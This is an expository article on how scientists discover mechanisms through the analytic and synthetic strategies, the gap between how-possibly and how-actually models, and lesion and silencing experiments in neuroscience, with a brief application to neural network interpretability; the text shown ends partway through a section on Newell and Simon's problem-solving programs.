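# Analytic and synthetic strategies for discovering mechanisms, and the difference between possible and actual mechanisms

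## Two ways to find out how something works

The analytic and synthetic strategies are two ways of discovering a mechanism, meaning the parts and operations by which a system does what it does. In the analytic strategy, a researcher starts from physical parts and interferes with them to learn what each one does. In the synthetic strategy, a researcher starts from the behaviour, proposes a set of operations that could produce it, then tests that proposal and looks for parts that carry the operations out. Philosophers of science described both strategies by studying the work of biologists and psychologists, and computer scientists now use both on trained neural networks. Either strategy can lead a researcher to a merely possible mechanism, which would produce the behaviour if it were present, instead of the actual mechanism, which does produce it.

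A pop-up toaster shows how the strategies differ. When you push down the lever, the bread comes up brown about two minutes later. Suppose nobody has the manual. An analytic investigator takes off the cover and finds what look like separate parts: wire ribbons along the slots, a spring, an electromagnet next to the lever, and a small circuit board. She disconnects them one at a time. She might find that without the ribbons the bread comes up on time but white, that without the spring it browns but stays down, and that without the electromagnet the lever won't stay down. She would conclude that the ribbons heat the bread, the spring lifts it, and the electromagnet holds the lever down.

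A synthetic investigator can leave the toaster's cover on. He reasons that there must be parts inside that heat the bread, hold it down, measure the time and let go. The timing is the hard part, so he thinks about what could do it. A strip of two metals bonded together bends as it warms, and it could trip a catch once it had bent far enough. A capacitor, which stores electric charge, could fill slowly and cut off the magnet at a set voltage. Either would bring the toast up after two minutes. But if he toasts a second slice straight after the first, a strip that is still warm should trip early, while a capacitor should take as long as before. He can therefore rule out one of his two ideas without opening the toaster. Somebody would have to take off the cover to rule out a timer he never thought of, such as clockwork, which would also take as long as before.

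### Parts, operations and the match between them

The phenomenon is the behaviour or capacity of a system that somebody wants to explain. In the toaster, it is the browning of bread for a set time. The mechanism is the set of parts that produce the phenomenon, together with their operations and organisation. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, illustrate this with the heart. Its four chambers contract and relax, its four valves stop the blood from running backwards, and the blood is a passive part that the others move. Listing these parts and operations is not enough to describe a pump, because the chambers and valves must also be organised, which means that they sit in the right order and act at the right moments.

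A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls a truism with consequences. What belongs to the mechanism depends on what one wants to explain. The crumb tray is part of the toaster but not part of the mechanism for browning bread. The toaster also needs a live wall socket, but the socket is a background condition because it performs none of the operations that make up the toasting. Biology has many background conditions, and they are easier to mistake for working parts than a wall socket is.

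Bechtel and Abrahamsen also distinguish a mechanism from models of it. Hearts pumped blood long before anyone understood them. Scientists explain a mechanism by representing it, perhaps with a diagram or a set of equations, and a representation can be wrong. It can even describe a mechanism that would work but isn't the one in nature.

*Causality and Scientific Inquiry* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of decomposition. Structural decomposition breaks the system into simpler components, while functional decomposition restates the phenomenon as a series of simpler operations. For the toaster, "ribbons, spring, magnet, circuit board" is a structural decomposition and "heat, hold, time, release" is a functional one. Localisation joins the two by assigning a component operation to a particular part. The toaster's listed parts and operations don't match one to one. The magnet both holds the bread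 down and releases it when the current stops, and the spring lifts the bread, an operation that the synthetic investigator left off his list.

### Bechtel and Richardson's account

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson gave the analytic and synthetic strategies their present form in *Discovering Complexity* (1993, reissued 2010). Bechtel describes the book as a major source for the "new mechanistic philosophy of science", a movement that looks for explanations in mechanisms, where earlier philosophers had looked for them in laws. The book's examples come from biology and psychology, such as how yeast ferments sugar into alcohol and how animals and people remember places.

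Researchers using the analytic strategy, in Bechtel and Richardson's words, "isolate components physically within the system and then determine what each does". They work from the bottom up, hoping to put the whole back together from what they learn about the components. Bechtel and Richardson trace this method to the eighteenth-century philosopher Étienne Condillac and find it in Lavoisier's chemistry and Cuvier's anatomy. Researchers using the synthetic strategy work from the top down. They "conjecture how the behavior of the system might be performed" by simpler operations, and only afterwards look for the parts "responsible for the several subtasks". Bechtel and Richardson connect this approach with functionalism in the philosophy of mind, the view that something is a memory or a belief because of what it does, not what it is made of.

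Researchers interfere with a system's parts because watching it run smoothly doesn't reveal what each part is doing. Bechtel and Richardson borrow an example from Herbert Simon, in which a bridge under normal traffic is just a flat surface, and the properties of its materials show only when it is overloaded. Overloading is crude, so experimenters usually prefer to inhibit one component and look for what goes missing, or to stimulate it and look for a surplus. The typical error of the analytic strategy is to assume that a part's function is whatever fails when it is removed, like calling a resistor a "hum-suppressor" because the radio hums without it.

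A researcher who uses the synthetic strategy must start with a hypothesis. She may write a computer program that performs the proposed operations and compare its performance with that of the real system. In biochemistry, researchers have sometimes built artificial systems to show that a proposed series of reactions could produce the observed result. The typical error of the synthetic strategy is to mistake operations that would produce the behaviour for the ones that actually do.

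Bechtel and Richardson use the chemist Justus Liebig as an example. In 1842 Liebig proposed a complete series of chemical transformations for animal nutrition, working only from the composition of food and waste products. Because food is chemically more complex than waste, he assumed that animals only break food down and release its energy. His scheme fitted the data he used, but it was wrong. The physiologist Claude Bernard later showed that animals also build up complex substances. Many different series of reactions could turn the same food into the same waste, so Liebig's data could not establish which one actually occurs.

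A synthetic proposal can also go wrong by naming component operations as complicated as the behaviour they are meant to explain. For example, saying that a toaster contains a component that makes toast does not explain how the toaster works.

Bechtel and Richardson regard the strategies as complementary. Interventions supply data for checking a synthetic model, and the model can help the experimenter interpret odd results from interventions. But they warn that even a researcher who uses both strategies can settle on a spurious explanation or assign an operation to a part too early.

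### Heuristics that can fail

Bechtel and Richardson describe decomposition and localisation as heuristics, which are rules of thumb for cutting a search down to a manageable size. They use chess as an example. If a game lasts sixty moves and each move offers about thirty legal alternatives, there are 30⁶⁰ possible games, or roughly 10⁸⁸, too many for anyone to search. So players assume something about what a good move will look like and examine only a few. But heuristics fail systematically. A heuristic misleads where its built-in assumption doesn't hold, and the person using it may not know in advance whether it does.

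Researchers who decompose a behaviour into component operations assume that there are only a few operations and that these affect one another very little, so their contributions can more or less be added up. Those who also localise the operations assume that something in the system really performs each one. This assumption is weaker than it may sound, because a single working unit can be spread across the whole system.

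Scientists often begin with the boldest claim, that one part is responsible for the entire phenomenon. Bechtel and Richardson call this direct localisation. Examples are the claims that vision is located in the rear lobes of the brain and that the cell nucleus controls heredity. Such claims guide the first models but seldom survive. Complex localisation usually replaces them, with several parts each performing a different operation and together producing the phenomenon. Bechtel and Richardson think scientists often learn more from a decomposition that fails than from one that succeeds, because the failure points to influences that nobody had included. That seems right as long as somebody notices the failure. If a wrong decomposition fits the available data, as Liebig's did, nothing reveals the error until new data arrive.

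### Near-decomposability

Both heuristics assume that the system is what Simon called nearly decomposable. In such a system, each subsystem behaves over the short run almost independently of what the others are doing at that moment, and over the long run it depends on the others only through their aggregate effect. Heat in a well-insulated house behaves roughly this way. The air within a room evens out quickly, while the neighbouring room affects it slowly and only through its overall temperature, so one can study the rooms separately without much error. The philosopher William Wimsatt suggested measuring near decomposability by comparing the size of the interactions within subsystems with the size of those between them. Bechtel and Richardson note that this measure would also estimate how much error to expect from a model that treats the parts as separate.

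An example they take from the biologist Richard Lewontin shows how interaction between parts can put a problem out of reach. Suppose we want to describe the genetic make-up of a population at *n* places on the chromosomes, each of which has *a* variants. If the places are independent, we only need to know how common each variant is at each place. That takes *n* × (*a* − 1) numbers, because the frequencies at each place add up to one, so the last can be calculated from the others. If the places are linked, so that certain variants tend to be inherited together, we need the frequency of every combination, which takes *aⁿ* − 1 numbers. For six places with two variants each, this is 6 numbers against 63. For six places with ten variants each, it is 54 against 999,999.

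Systems differ in how far they meet the condition. At one end are aggregates, in which the behaviour of the whole is close to a sum of the behaviour of the parts, as in the movement of a herd. In between are what Bechtel and Richardson call component systems and Simon calls nearly decomposable systems. Their organisation matters to the whole, but each part still works by its own internal principles, so it can be studied in isolation. At the other end are integrated systems, where feedback and mutual correction help to determine what each part does, so a part removed from the system may no longer do what one wanted to study.

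Simon had two reasons to expect near-decomposability in nature. The first is that physical forces differ greatly in strength. The interactions that hold an atomic nucleus together involve energies of some 140 million electron volts, the bonds that join atoms into molecules about 5 electron volts, and the bonds that fold large molecules into shape about half an electron volt. A chemist who studies how two large molecules interact can therefore mostly ignore what goes on inside the nuclei. The second reason is that evolution should get to complex organisms sooner if it can build them out of stable pieces. Simon argued this with a fable about two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts and are often interrupted to take orders. One assembles stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, and so on, and loses only a little work at each interruption, while the other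 has to start the watch again.

The fable explains how complex things come to exist, but not what happens to them afterwards. Wimsatt and the biologist Richard Levins pointed out that parts which have come together can specialise and adapt to one another, making the system less decomposable over time. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, were once free-living organisms, but nobody could now understand what they do without considering the rest of the cell. Silberstein and Chemero went further in 2013, arguing that decomposition and localisation often fail in complex biological systems. A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, attributes this to how parts depend on their context and on constraints that act on the whole system.

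This objection counts against anyone who assumes that living things must divide neatly into parts. It is weaker against Bechtel and Richardson, who leave open whether complex natural systems are decomposable and say that the assumption may be only a fruitful starting point. Later philosophers have also loosened the link between mechanisms and decomposability, and the minimal definition of a mechanism reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not require separable parts. Still, a researcher who wants to find a mechanism by taking a system apart needs the system to be at least partly decomposable.

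### From how-possibly to how-actually

A model can reproduce a behaviour correctly without showing how that behaviour is actually produced. The philosopher Carl Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, illustrates this with two sticks marked with numbers, each at a distance from the end proportional to its logarithm. Because log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*, adding two lengths multiplies the corresponding numbers. To multiply 2 by 3, a person slides one stick until its 1 lies against the 2 on the other, then finds its 3, which lies against 6. This adds a length of 0.301 (the logarithm of 2) to a length of 0.477 (the logarithm of 3), giving 0.778 (the logarithm of 6). The sticks multiply correctly for a whole range of numbers, but most people do not multiply by adding lengths, so the sticks do not show how a person works out a product.

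Craver arranges models of mechanisms on a scale. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could together produce the phenomenon, but the modeller may have no idea whether those parts exist or can do what the model describes. For example, one can simulate some of human vision in the programming language LISP without supposing that the brain runs LISP's basic commands. How-plausibly models are more or less consistent with what researchers already know about the system's parts and their organisation. A how-actually model describes the real parts, activities and organisation that produce the phenomenon in the system under study. Craver thinks that only how-actually models are adequate explanations, though he grants that how-possibly models help researchers explore the possible mechanisms.

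The toaster investigator's bending-strip model starts on this scale as a how-possibly model. It becomes more plausible if the second slice does come up early, and if he opens the case and watches a strip bend and trip the catch, he has good reason to call it a how-actually model. The scale mixes how much evidence there is for a model with whether the model is true. The strip was either in the toaster or not from the start, and none of his experiments changed that. A lucky guess can describe the actual mechanism before anyone has grounds to believe it, and a well-supported model can still turn out false.

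Craver has a separate scale for how complete a model is. A mechanism sketch is at the low end because it has gaps. Some are marked with a black box or a question mark, while others are hidden by words like "encode" or "process". But completeness is not evidence of truth. A description of the two sticks could give the position of every mark to five decimal places and still be wrong about how people multiply.

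### Trained neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number called its activation. In the first layer, the activations represent the input, such as the brightness of the dots in a picture. A typical unit in a later layer multiplies each activation it takes from the layer before by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule, such as turning negative totals into zero. With inputs of 4 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the total is 1, and so is the activation. The activations of the last layer give the network's answer. Engineers choose the number of layers and units, but not the weights, which usually start out random. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this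 a very large number of times. A large network has billions of these learned weights. Its designers can look up any weight or activation and still not know how the network reaches its answers, because nobody planned the steps. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should look for the mechanisms of such systems, much as life scientists do for organisms. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, names several candidates for the parts of these mechanisms: single units (or "neurons"), whole layers, patterns of activation, and circuits, which are subsets of units and connections that researchers credit with one task. Engineers set the boundaries of the units and layers before training, but training does not force the learned operations to fit within those boundaries.

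## Removing, stimulating and recording parts

Biologists who follow the analytic strategy use three basic experiments. They can remove or silence a part and see what the animal can no longer do. They can stimulate the part and see what the animal does. Or they can leave it alone and record its activity while the animal performs a task. People have often drawn much bolder conclusions about the part than the modest ones these experiments support.

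### What each experiment can establish

*Neurophilosophical Foundations 3*, a set of lecture slides, uses a car to illustrate the trouble with removing parts. You open the bonnet, take something out, and find that the car no longer drives in reverse. The car has one engine, which turns the wheels in either direction, so it would be rash to conclude that you had removed a "reverse engine". You may have taken out a link between the engine and the wheels, or some of the controls that select reverse. You know that the car, in its present state, can't reverse without the part, but not what the part did.

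The same holds for a lesion, which is localised damage to the brain. Bechtel notes in *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience* that a lesion can interrupt an operation by destroying the region that performs it, cutting off that region's inputs, or cutting off the feedback that regulates it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using lesions alone. They face the same problem when they switch off units in a trained neural network, which is called ablation.

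If stimulating a spot in the brain produces a movement, then activity there is enough to trigger the movement, as long as the rest of the brain is in place, but the movement may not normally start there. The physiologist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by switching on a current in its brain, and claimed to have found a centre that inhibits aggression. According to *Neurophilosophical Foundations 3*, Elliot Valenstein objected that Delgado had activated a pathway that controls movement. Making the bull turn aside would stop its charge even if it were still aggressive.

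Recording doesn't disturb the part much, but it yields only correlations. In 1926 Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman trimmed a muscle until they could record from a single sensory nerve fibre. The fibre fired faster when they hung a heavier weight from the muscle, and fastest just after they had added one. They could conclude that its firing carries information about changes in stretch, but they couldn't tell from the recordings how the rest of the nervous system uses that information. Bechtel makes the same point about the visual cortex, where recordings show which stimulus drives a cell but not what the cell contributes to seeing.

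A researcher must also think of the right stimulus. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel tried to stimulate cells in the visual cortex with spots of light and got no clear response. Then a slide stuck in the projector and cast a bar of light, and a cell fired strongly. They later found cells that respond to bars at particular angles. Without the jammed slide, they might have kept believing that the cells were unresponsive or their equipment was faulty.

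In people, researchers mostly record blood flow, which rises where neurons are more active. The whole brain is active all the time, and a mental task raises its energy use by less than 5 per cent over rest, so experimenters usually scan a person doing two similar tasks and subtract one image from the other. In a study from the late 1980s, Steven Petersen and colleagues had people either read a noun aloud or read a noun and say a related verb. After the subtraction, extra blood flow remained in the left prefrontal cortex, and Petersen's group attributed the processing of meaning needed to find a verb to this area. In 1991 Chris Frith's group found extra activity both there and in Wernicke's area, in the temporal lobe, but attributed the processing of meaning only to Wernicke's area. Both groups had good evidence that the areas were active, but neither could tell from a scan what the areas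 were doing. The subtraction also assumes that the task is nearly decomposable, so that finding a verb adds an operation to reading without changing the reading itself.

### Tan and H.M.

In April 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca met a patient named Leborgne, who had gangrene in his right leg and had been in hospital for twenty years. Leborgne had first lost the ability to speak, though he could still make sounds and say a few words. One of them, "tan", became his nickname. Later he lost feeling on his right side and became paralysed. He died a week after meeting Broca, who then examined his brain.

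By then the damage was massive and centred on the third fold of the left frontal lobe. Broca argued that it had probably begun there, in the years when Leborgne's only trouble was speech, and concluded that this fold was the seat of articulate speech. His argument depended on inferring the state of Leborgne's brain some two decades earlier, which he could not inspect.

Broca found more patients who fitted his claim, but doctors also kept reporting people with frontal damage who spoke normally, and people who had trouble speaking but no frontal damage. Later researchers still linked the area to language but changed their minds about which operation it performs. In the 1970s many of them thought the deficit was one of grammar. Today most think that language depends on many areas, each performing a different operation. Bechtel also reports that the regions different researchers call "Broca's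 area" vary a good deal and sometimes don't overlap at all.

The surgeon William Scoville chose the site of the damage in the patient H.M. (Henry Molaison), removing large parts of the inner temporal lobes on both sides to relieve severe epilepsy. The seizures eased, but for the rest of his life H.M. could not remember events from after the operation or from several years before it. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus, which was in the removed region, is necessary for forming new memories of events.

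Scoville had meant to remove the hippocampus, but according to *Neurophilosophical Foundations 3*, brain scans in 1998 indicated that he had left part of it, which had since wasted away, and had damaged neighbouring areas. For four decades, researchers had been interpreting a lesion whose exact extent they didn't know. They also couldn't tell from the amnesia what the hippocampus does. It might store memories of events, or it might only regulate access to memories stored elsewhere. H.M. kept older memories, which counts against the idea that the hippocampus stores all memories of events permanently, but several other possibilities remain.

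### Double dissociation

H.M. couldn't remember new events, but he could learn some new skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he got better at it over three days without remembering that he had practised. This is a single dissociation, in which damage disrupts one activity and largely spares another.

A region may serve both memory for events and the learning of skills even if damage to it abolishes only the first, because remembering events may demand more of the region's capacity. Suppose that remembering an event takes 80 per cent of that capacity and learning a skill takes 40. Damage that leaves 60 per cent will then abolish memory for events and spare the learning of the skill.

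Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage in one place disrupts activity A and largely spares B, while damage in another place does the reverse. In the example with 80 and 40 per cent, no amount of damage could disrupt the skill and spare memory for events, so a patient with that pattern would rule out the explanation. In the classic case from language, patients with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while those with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

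Bechtel reports that researchers have produced double dissociations by damaging a single artificial neural network in different ways, even when they knew it had no separate subsystems. A double dissociation is therefore less compelling evidence that the brain performs two activities separately than many neuropsychologists have taken it to be. For example, one patient may struggle with the rules of pronunciation and another with the exceptions. This doesn't establish that the brain has a set of rules and a separate mental dictionary, because a single network with neither can break down in both ways.

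Even a double dissociation that does reflect separate parts doesn't identify the operations those parts perform. It gives a researcher reason to think that activity A requires something B doesn't, and that B requires something A doesn't. To say what, she needs a functional decomposition of both activities. Petersen and Julie Fiez, whom Bechtel quotes, say that there is no "tennis forehand area" in the brain. Hitting a forehand draws on many simpler operations, which researchers could hope to localise. A lesion doesn't show which operations it has disrupted, so psychologists have to propose them, often by thinking about how a task could be done at all. Even the most carefully chosen lesion studies therefore borrow from the synthetic strategy.

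### Parts that are easy to find

Some errors begin before the experiment, when a researcher decides where to look. The forum post *Reductionist research strategies and their biases* transcribes and annotates the philosopher William Wimsatt's list of biases in research that explains wholes by their parts. Wimsatt reasons that no one can study a real system in all its complexity, so a researcher has to draw a boundary around something and simplify on both sides of it. She needs the parts for her explanation, so she simplifies the surroundings first and more severely. As a result, she will tend to overestimate the role of the parts inside the boundary and underestimate the role of their context.

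One item on the list concerns anchoring every description to whatever kind of thing is most solid or salient. Neuroscientists are often tempted to do this because their methods make some parts easier to study than others. Camillo Golgi's silver stain made single neurons visible, but it colours only a few of the neurons in a piece of tissue, and Bechtel remarks that a century later nobody understood why it stains those ones. Recording is easiest near the senses and the muscles, because there the experimenter can guess what a cell's activity might relate to. The surface of the brain is the easiest part to cut, but *A robust role for motor cortex* points out that knives, suction and heat can also damage deeper areas and sever nerve fibres that only pass through the target region. Some later researchers switched to toxins that kill cell bodies and leave the passing fibres intact.

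Researchers also prefer systems that behave regularly, and such systems can be unusual. *Reductionist research strategies and their biases* gives an example from Jeffrey Schank, who found that laboratory rats with a dependable four-day reproductive cycle are insensitive to chemical signals from other rats. A scientist who chose these rats for their regular cycles would probably conclude that internal parts alone control the cycle. That might be true of her rats, but she would miss that other rats' cycles respond to their neighbours.

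Another bias is to stop looking for functions after finding one. Haemoglobin transports nitric oxide as well as oxygen, but it was easy to stop looking once its role in carrying oxygen was known. A deletion experiment can encourage a similar mistake when several parts share an operation, because showing that one part is necessary may distract researchers from the others.

Wimsatt argued that these habits hide one another's effects. If an experimenter keeps the surroundings constant, she collects no data that could reveal their influence, so her simplified model of them appears to work. He suggested checking whether a result survives different methods and assumptions, and studying the system at more than one level of organisation at once. Redrawing the boundary is also a useful check, because the simplifications move with it. Researchers can still take systems apart, but they have reason to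 distrust a localisation most when the part was the easiest one to reach.

### Radios and hearts

The psychologist Richard Gregory gave the example of a "hum-suppressor", a radio part named for the hum that starts when it is removed. The remaining parts produce that hum. In Wimsatt's version, an engine sputters after somebody removes a spark plug. The plug ignites fuel in one cylinder, and the engine sputters because the other cylinders keep firing without it. Someone who named the plug after the symptom would call it a "sputter suppressor". Engineers avoid this mistake because they know what the components were built to do. Biologists have no list of what each part is for, though researchers have since tried lesions on a microprocessor, where they could check their conclusions.

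A different mistake is to count a background condition, such as the toaster's wall socket, as a working part. Craver proposed a test for telling components from background conditions, which he called mutual manipulability. Take an activity of a whole, such as a person memorising a list, and an activity of something inside it, such as the firing of cells in the hippocampus. The cells count as a component if three conditions hold:

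- The cells are a part of the person.
- An experimenter can change the memorising by intervening on the firing.
- An experimenter can change the firing by getting the person to memorise something.

The test combines the three basic experiments. Silencing and stimulating the cells check the second condition, and recording from them during the task checks the third. The test also excludes the wall socket, because it is not a part of the toaster.

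The heart is harder to exclude. Suppose the task is to complete a word that begins with "mot". If the heart stops, the person cannot complete the word. If the task is difficult enough to raise the pulse, setting the task changes the heartbeat. Although nobody thinks that hearts complete words, the heart meets all three conditions, because it is also a part of the person.

Craver answers that background conditions have blunt effects. Stopping the heart abolishes word completion along with everything else a person can do, while intervening on a real component can change the task slightly or selectively. This gets most cases right, but bluntness comes in degrees. A modest fall in the brain's blood supply may slow thinking without ending it, and some real components, such as the areas that process what the eyes see, serve very many tasks. A better sign is whether changing the part can change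 which answer the person gives. Changing the heart rate won't make someone answer "mother" instead of "motor", but changing activity in the cells that retrieve words might. An experiment that only compares success with failure can't detect this difference.

### When silencing and cutting disagree

Switching a part off temporarily to learn what it does has an advantage over removing it. An animal with a lesion needs days to recover from surgery, and its brain can reorganise in the meantime, so it may differ from a normal animal in more than the missing region. Temporary silencing leaves no time for this reorganisation. Drugs can silence a region for hours. With optogenetics, researchers make chosen neurons produce light-sensitive proteins, then use light to switch those neurons on or off within milliseconds.

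Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that switching a region off briefly can be the more misleading method. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Over many sessions, each rat settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers then injected a tiny amount of muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the area of motor cortex that controls the forelimb in five trained rats. Performance dropped sharply and the paw movements became disorderly. Two of the rats later received larger doses and then made only a few single presses, earning no rewards. In five other rats with light-sensitive proteins in the motor cortex, stimulating it with light as they made the first press also disrupted the skill.

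Trained rats can perform the skill without motor cortex, although someone with only these results would conclude that it produces the learned movements. The same laboratory had already removed motor cortex from trained rats, which performed the skill as well as before when first tested five to ten days later. The lesions were far larger than the region that the drug silenced. One rat that went through both procedures did badly under the lowest dose of muscimol, but ten days after the researchers had destroyed its motor cortex, it pressed the lever as it always had. Relearning can't explain this, because the rats had no practice between the operation and the test.

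To find out why, Otchy and colleagues turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. A region called Nif excites another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, and when the birds sang again two days later, their songs were about the same as before. In five other birds they silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds usually sang within twenty minutes, but their songs were degraded and resembled the babbling of young finches or of adults without HVC. This wasn't because the drug had leaked into HVC, since injecting the same dose up to half a millimetre above Nif, closer to HVC, didn't change the song.

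They then recorded from HVC in eleven birds while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. In four of the birds, the current destroyed more than 80 per cent of Nif. Activity in HVC fell steeply and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, so roughly two thirds of the loss had gone after that time. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. The song was normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC was normal by the third, apart from the drift expected in such recordings. Across all the birds, HVC's activity changed more when more of Nif had been destroyed, with correlations of about 0.9 in absolute value.

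The likely explanation is that HVC normally relies on steady excitation from Nif and falters when that excitation suddenly stops. Otchy and colleagues modelled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next, with Nif adding some excitation along the way. When they removed Nif from the model, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, and the chain ran slowly or stopped early. The chain recovered when they let each neuron adjust its threshold to restore its usual firing rate. The model predicted that birds would temporarily break off their songs and sing more slowly, and they did both. Threshold adjustment remains only a possible mechanism of recovery, because the researchers couldn't exclude others. They had not traced the downstream circuit in the rats, so applying the explanation to rats is an extrapolation from the birds.

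Otchy's team call a region "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour depends on and can't get elsewhere. Nif and motor cortex appear to be permissive for performing these skills. They resemble the heart in the word task, except that the brain can learn to do without them. Motor cortex still matters for learning, since rats without it could not learn the lever task.

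Lesions can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making an important part appear unnecessary. *Methods matter*, a guide to interference techniques, gives an example from the control of eye movements in primates. Stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes the eyes jump. An animal that permanently loses one of these areas has trouble moving its eyes only for a while, but the trouble lasts if it loses both. A researcher who removed only the frontal eye field and waited before testing the animal might wrongly conclude that the area had no role in moving the eyes.

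Behaviour can also recover even when the mechanism behind it has changed. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes experiments in which researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then returned to very close to the original. Yet single neurons in HVC still fired less than normal when the birds weren't singing, and one brain rhythm remained unusually strong. The mechanism that produces the recovered song may therefore differ somewhat from the original one.

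### Combining interventions

Researchers usually respond to these problems by using several techniques. In *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress*, Sullivan (2016) uses the Otchy study as her example. She argues that if the team had used only optogenetics, they would probably have concluded that motor cortex executes the learned movements. They noticed the problem because they compared a new technique with lesions, whose weaknesses researchers had known for decades, and then looked beyond the region they had silenced to the circuits it feeds. She thinks neuroscientists need to do both before they can trust causal claims about a new tool.

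Her argument applies only if the techniques go wrong in different ways. In the rats, the drug and the light led to the same wrong conclusion because both disturbed the circuit suddenly. A count of the methods supporting each conclusion would have been two to one in favour of the wrong conclusion. Bechtel also cautions that researchers often adjust a new technique until its results match those of an older one, so the researchers themselves produce some of the agreement.

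Varying the size and location of the disturbance also helps. In the finch experiments, researchers injected above Nif and compared lesions of different sizes. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes the trade-off in auditory cortex. Researchers who silence too wide an area will overestimate the target's importance because they have also disturbed its neighbours, but if they silence too little, they may underestimate it because the spared part can be enough for the task.

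Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, tried to combine the advantages of lesions and brief silencing in the same animals. They trained thirteen mice to lick when they saw a faint pattern, and used light to silence the primary visual cortex in three stages. For six days they silenced it on a third of the trials, and the mice needed much stronger patterns on those trials. For the next six days they silenced it throughout each session, and from the first day the mice detected patterns nearly as well as usual. Then the researchers returned to silencing it on a third of the trials.

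The critical test was the return to brief silencing, which brought the deficit back almost at once. If the visual cortex had been merely permissive, and other areas had adjusted to working without it, brief silencing should no longer have mattered. The researchers conclude that the visual cortex is instructive, and that the mice use it by default for the task but switch to some other route when it stays unavailable.

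The mice didn't start each session of continuous silencing badly and improve during it, as we would expect if the other areas had readjusted between sessions, while the light was off. The continuous light reduced activity in the visual cortex by only about 76 per cent, so the mice may have learned to use what was left. However, seven mice whose visual cortex the researchers had surgically removed also recovered much of their ability, though not all of it. Those mice also lost many cells in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, so their remaining deficit might not come from the missing cortex.

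The three-stage design is an improvement, but silencing a region for a long time doesn't always have the same effect as removing it. Quintana and colleagues cite another study in which mice that had learned to tell tones apart recovered this ability within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but didn't recover it when researchers silenced the region with light over the same period. Removal may set off compensation that silencing doesn't.

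### Systems that may not come apart

All these remedies require parts with stable operations. Silberstein and Chemero deny that every system has such parts. They take mechanistic explanation to consist of decomposition and localisation, and argue that some good explanations in systems neuroscience involve neither. Their examples include models that treat the brain as a single network and explain its behaviour by the pattern of connections, or by equations in which every variable depends on the others. If what a region does changes with the state of the whole network, there may be no fixed operation to assign to it. In their view, philosophers who favour mechanisms must either broaden their concept of mechanism to cover such cases or admit that some explanations are not mechanistic.

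Imaging studies give the objection some support. Critics complain that the search for localised functions is bound to succeed, because some area will always show a statistically significant increase in activity if researchers compare enough images. *Neurophilosophical Foundations 3* gives three replies. The images show clear patterns instead of scattered activity. They often agree with other evidence, as when reading activates visual areas and speaking activates motor areas. They also fit a theory in which the brain processes words along two pathways, one direct and one through associations of meaning. But the agreement with other evidence is clearest in areas closely connected to the senses and muscles, where localisation was always most likely to work.

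Mechanists such as Bechtel and Abrahamsen have mostly broadened the idea of a mechanism. They agree that taking a system apart is not enough when its parts interact strongly, and say that researchers must then recombine the parts in a mathematical model to see how they behave together. On this view, a network model still describes a mechanism as long as its nodes and connections stand for real parts and real influences.

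HVC is a good example of what the mechanists have in mind. In the chain model, the song's timing comes from activity passing along the whole chain, not from any single neuron. The neurons also change their thresholds when the input from Nif disappears, so what each one does depends on its surroundings. It would be hard to discover any of this by removing neurons one by one and listing the effects. Still, the model is made of neurons, connections and thresholds, and it correctly predicted how the song would break down. The mechanists' answer is convincing for systems like this one, but less so for a model whose nodes are just regions marked off on a scan, with no independent evidence that each region works as a unit.

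## Models built from behaviour, and why many fit

Psychologists can seldom take apart the mechanism behind a person's thinking, so they have relied heavily on the synthetic strategy. A researcher first describes the task exactly: what information a person receives, what counts as an answer, and what the person may already know. The researcher then proposes simple operations, such as storing a digit or comparing two symbols, and rules that determine which operation comes next. These rules are easy to leave out. The computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell (1972), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, complained that psychologists often drew flow diagrams too vague to perform the task they were meant to explain. If the model is complete, the researcher can run it and compare its answers with people's.

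Matching answers is a weak test of a model, because many procedures lead to the same answer. A child can get 8 from 2 + 6 by starting at 2 and counting six more, or by starting at 6 and counting two more. If she always starts from the first number, 2 + 6 should take her longer than 6 + 2, but the two sums should take equally long if she always starts from the larger number. She might also lose count more often when she has more to count. Researchers therefore compare times and errors as well as answers.

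### Programs that solve puzzles

Newell and the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon built some of the first models of this kind. Their General Problem Solver, which they wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s, compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and searches for an operation that reduces it. If the program can't apply that operation yet, it sets the smaller goal of making the operation possible. To find out whether people work this way, Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud while they did logic exercises, and compared the transcripts with the program's sequence of goals and steps.

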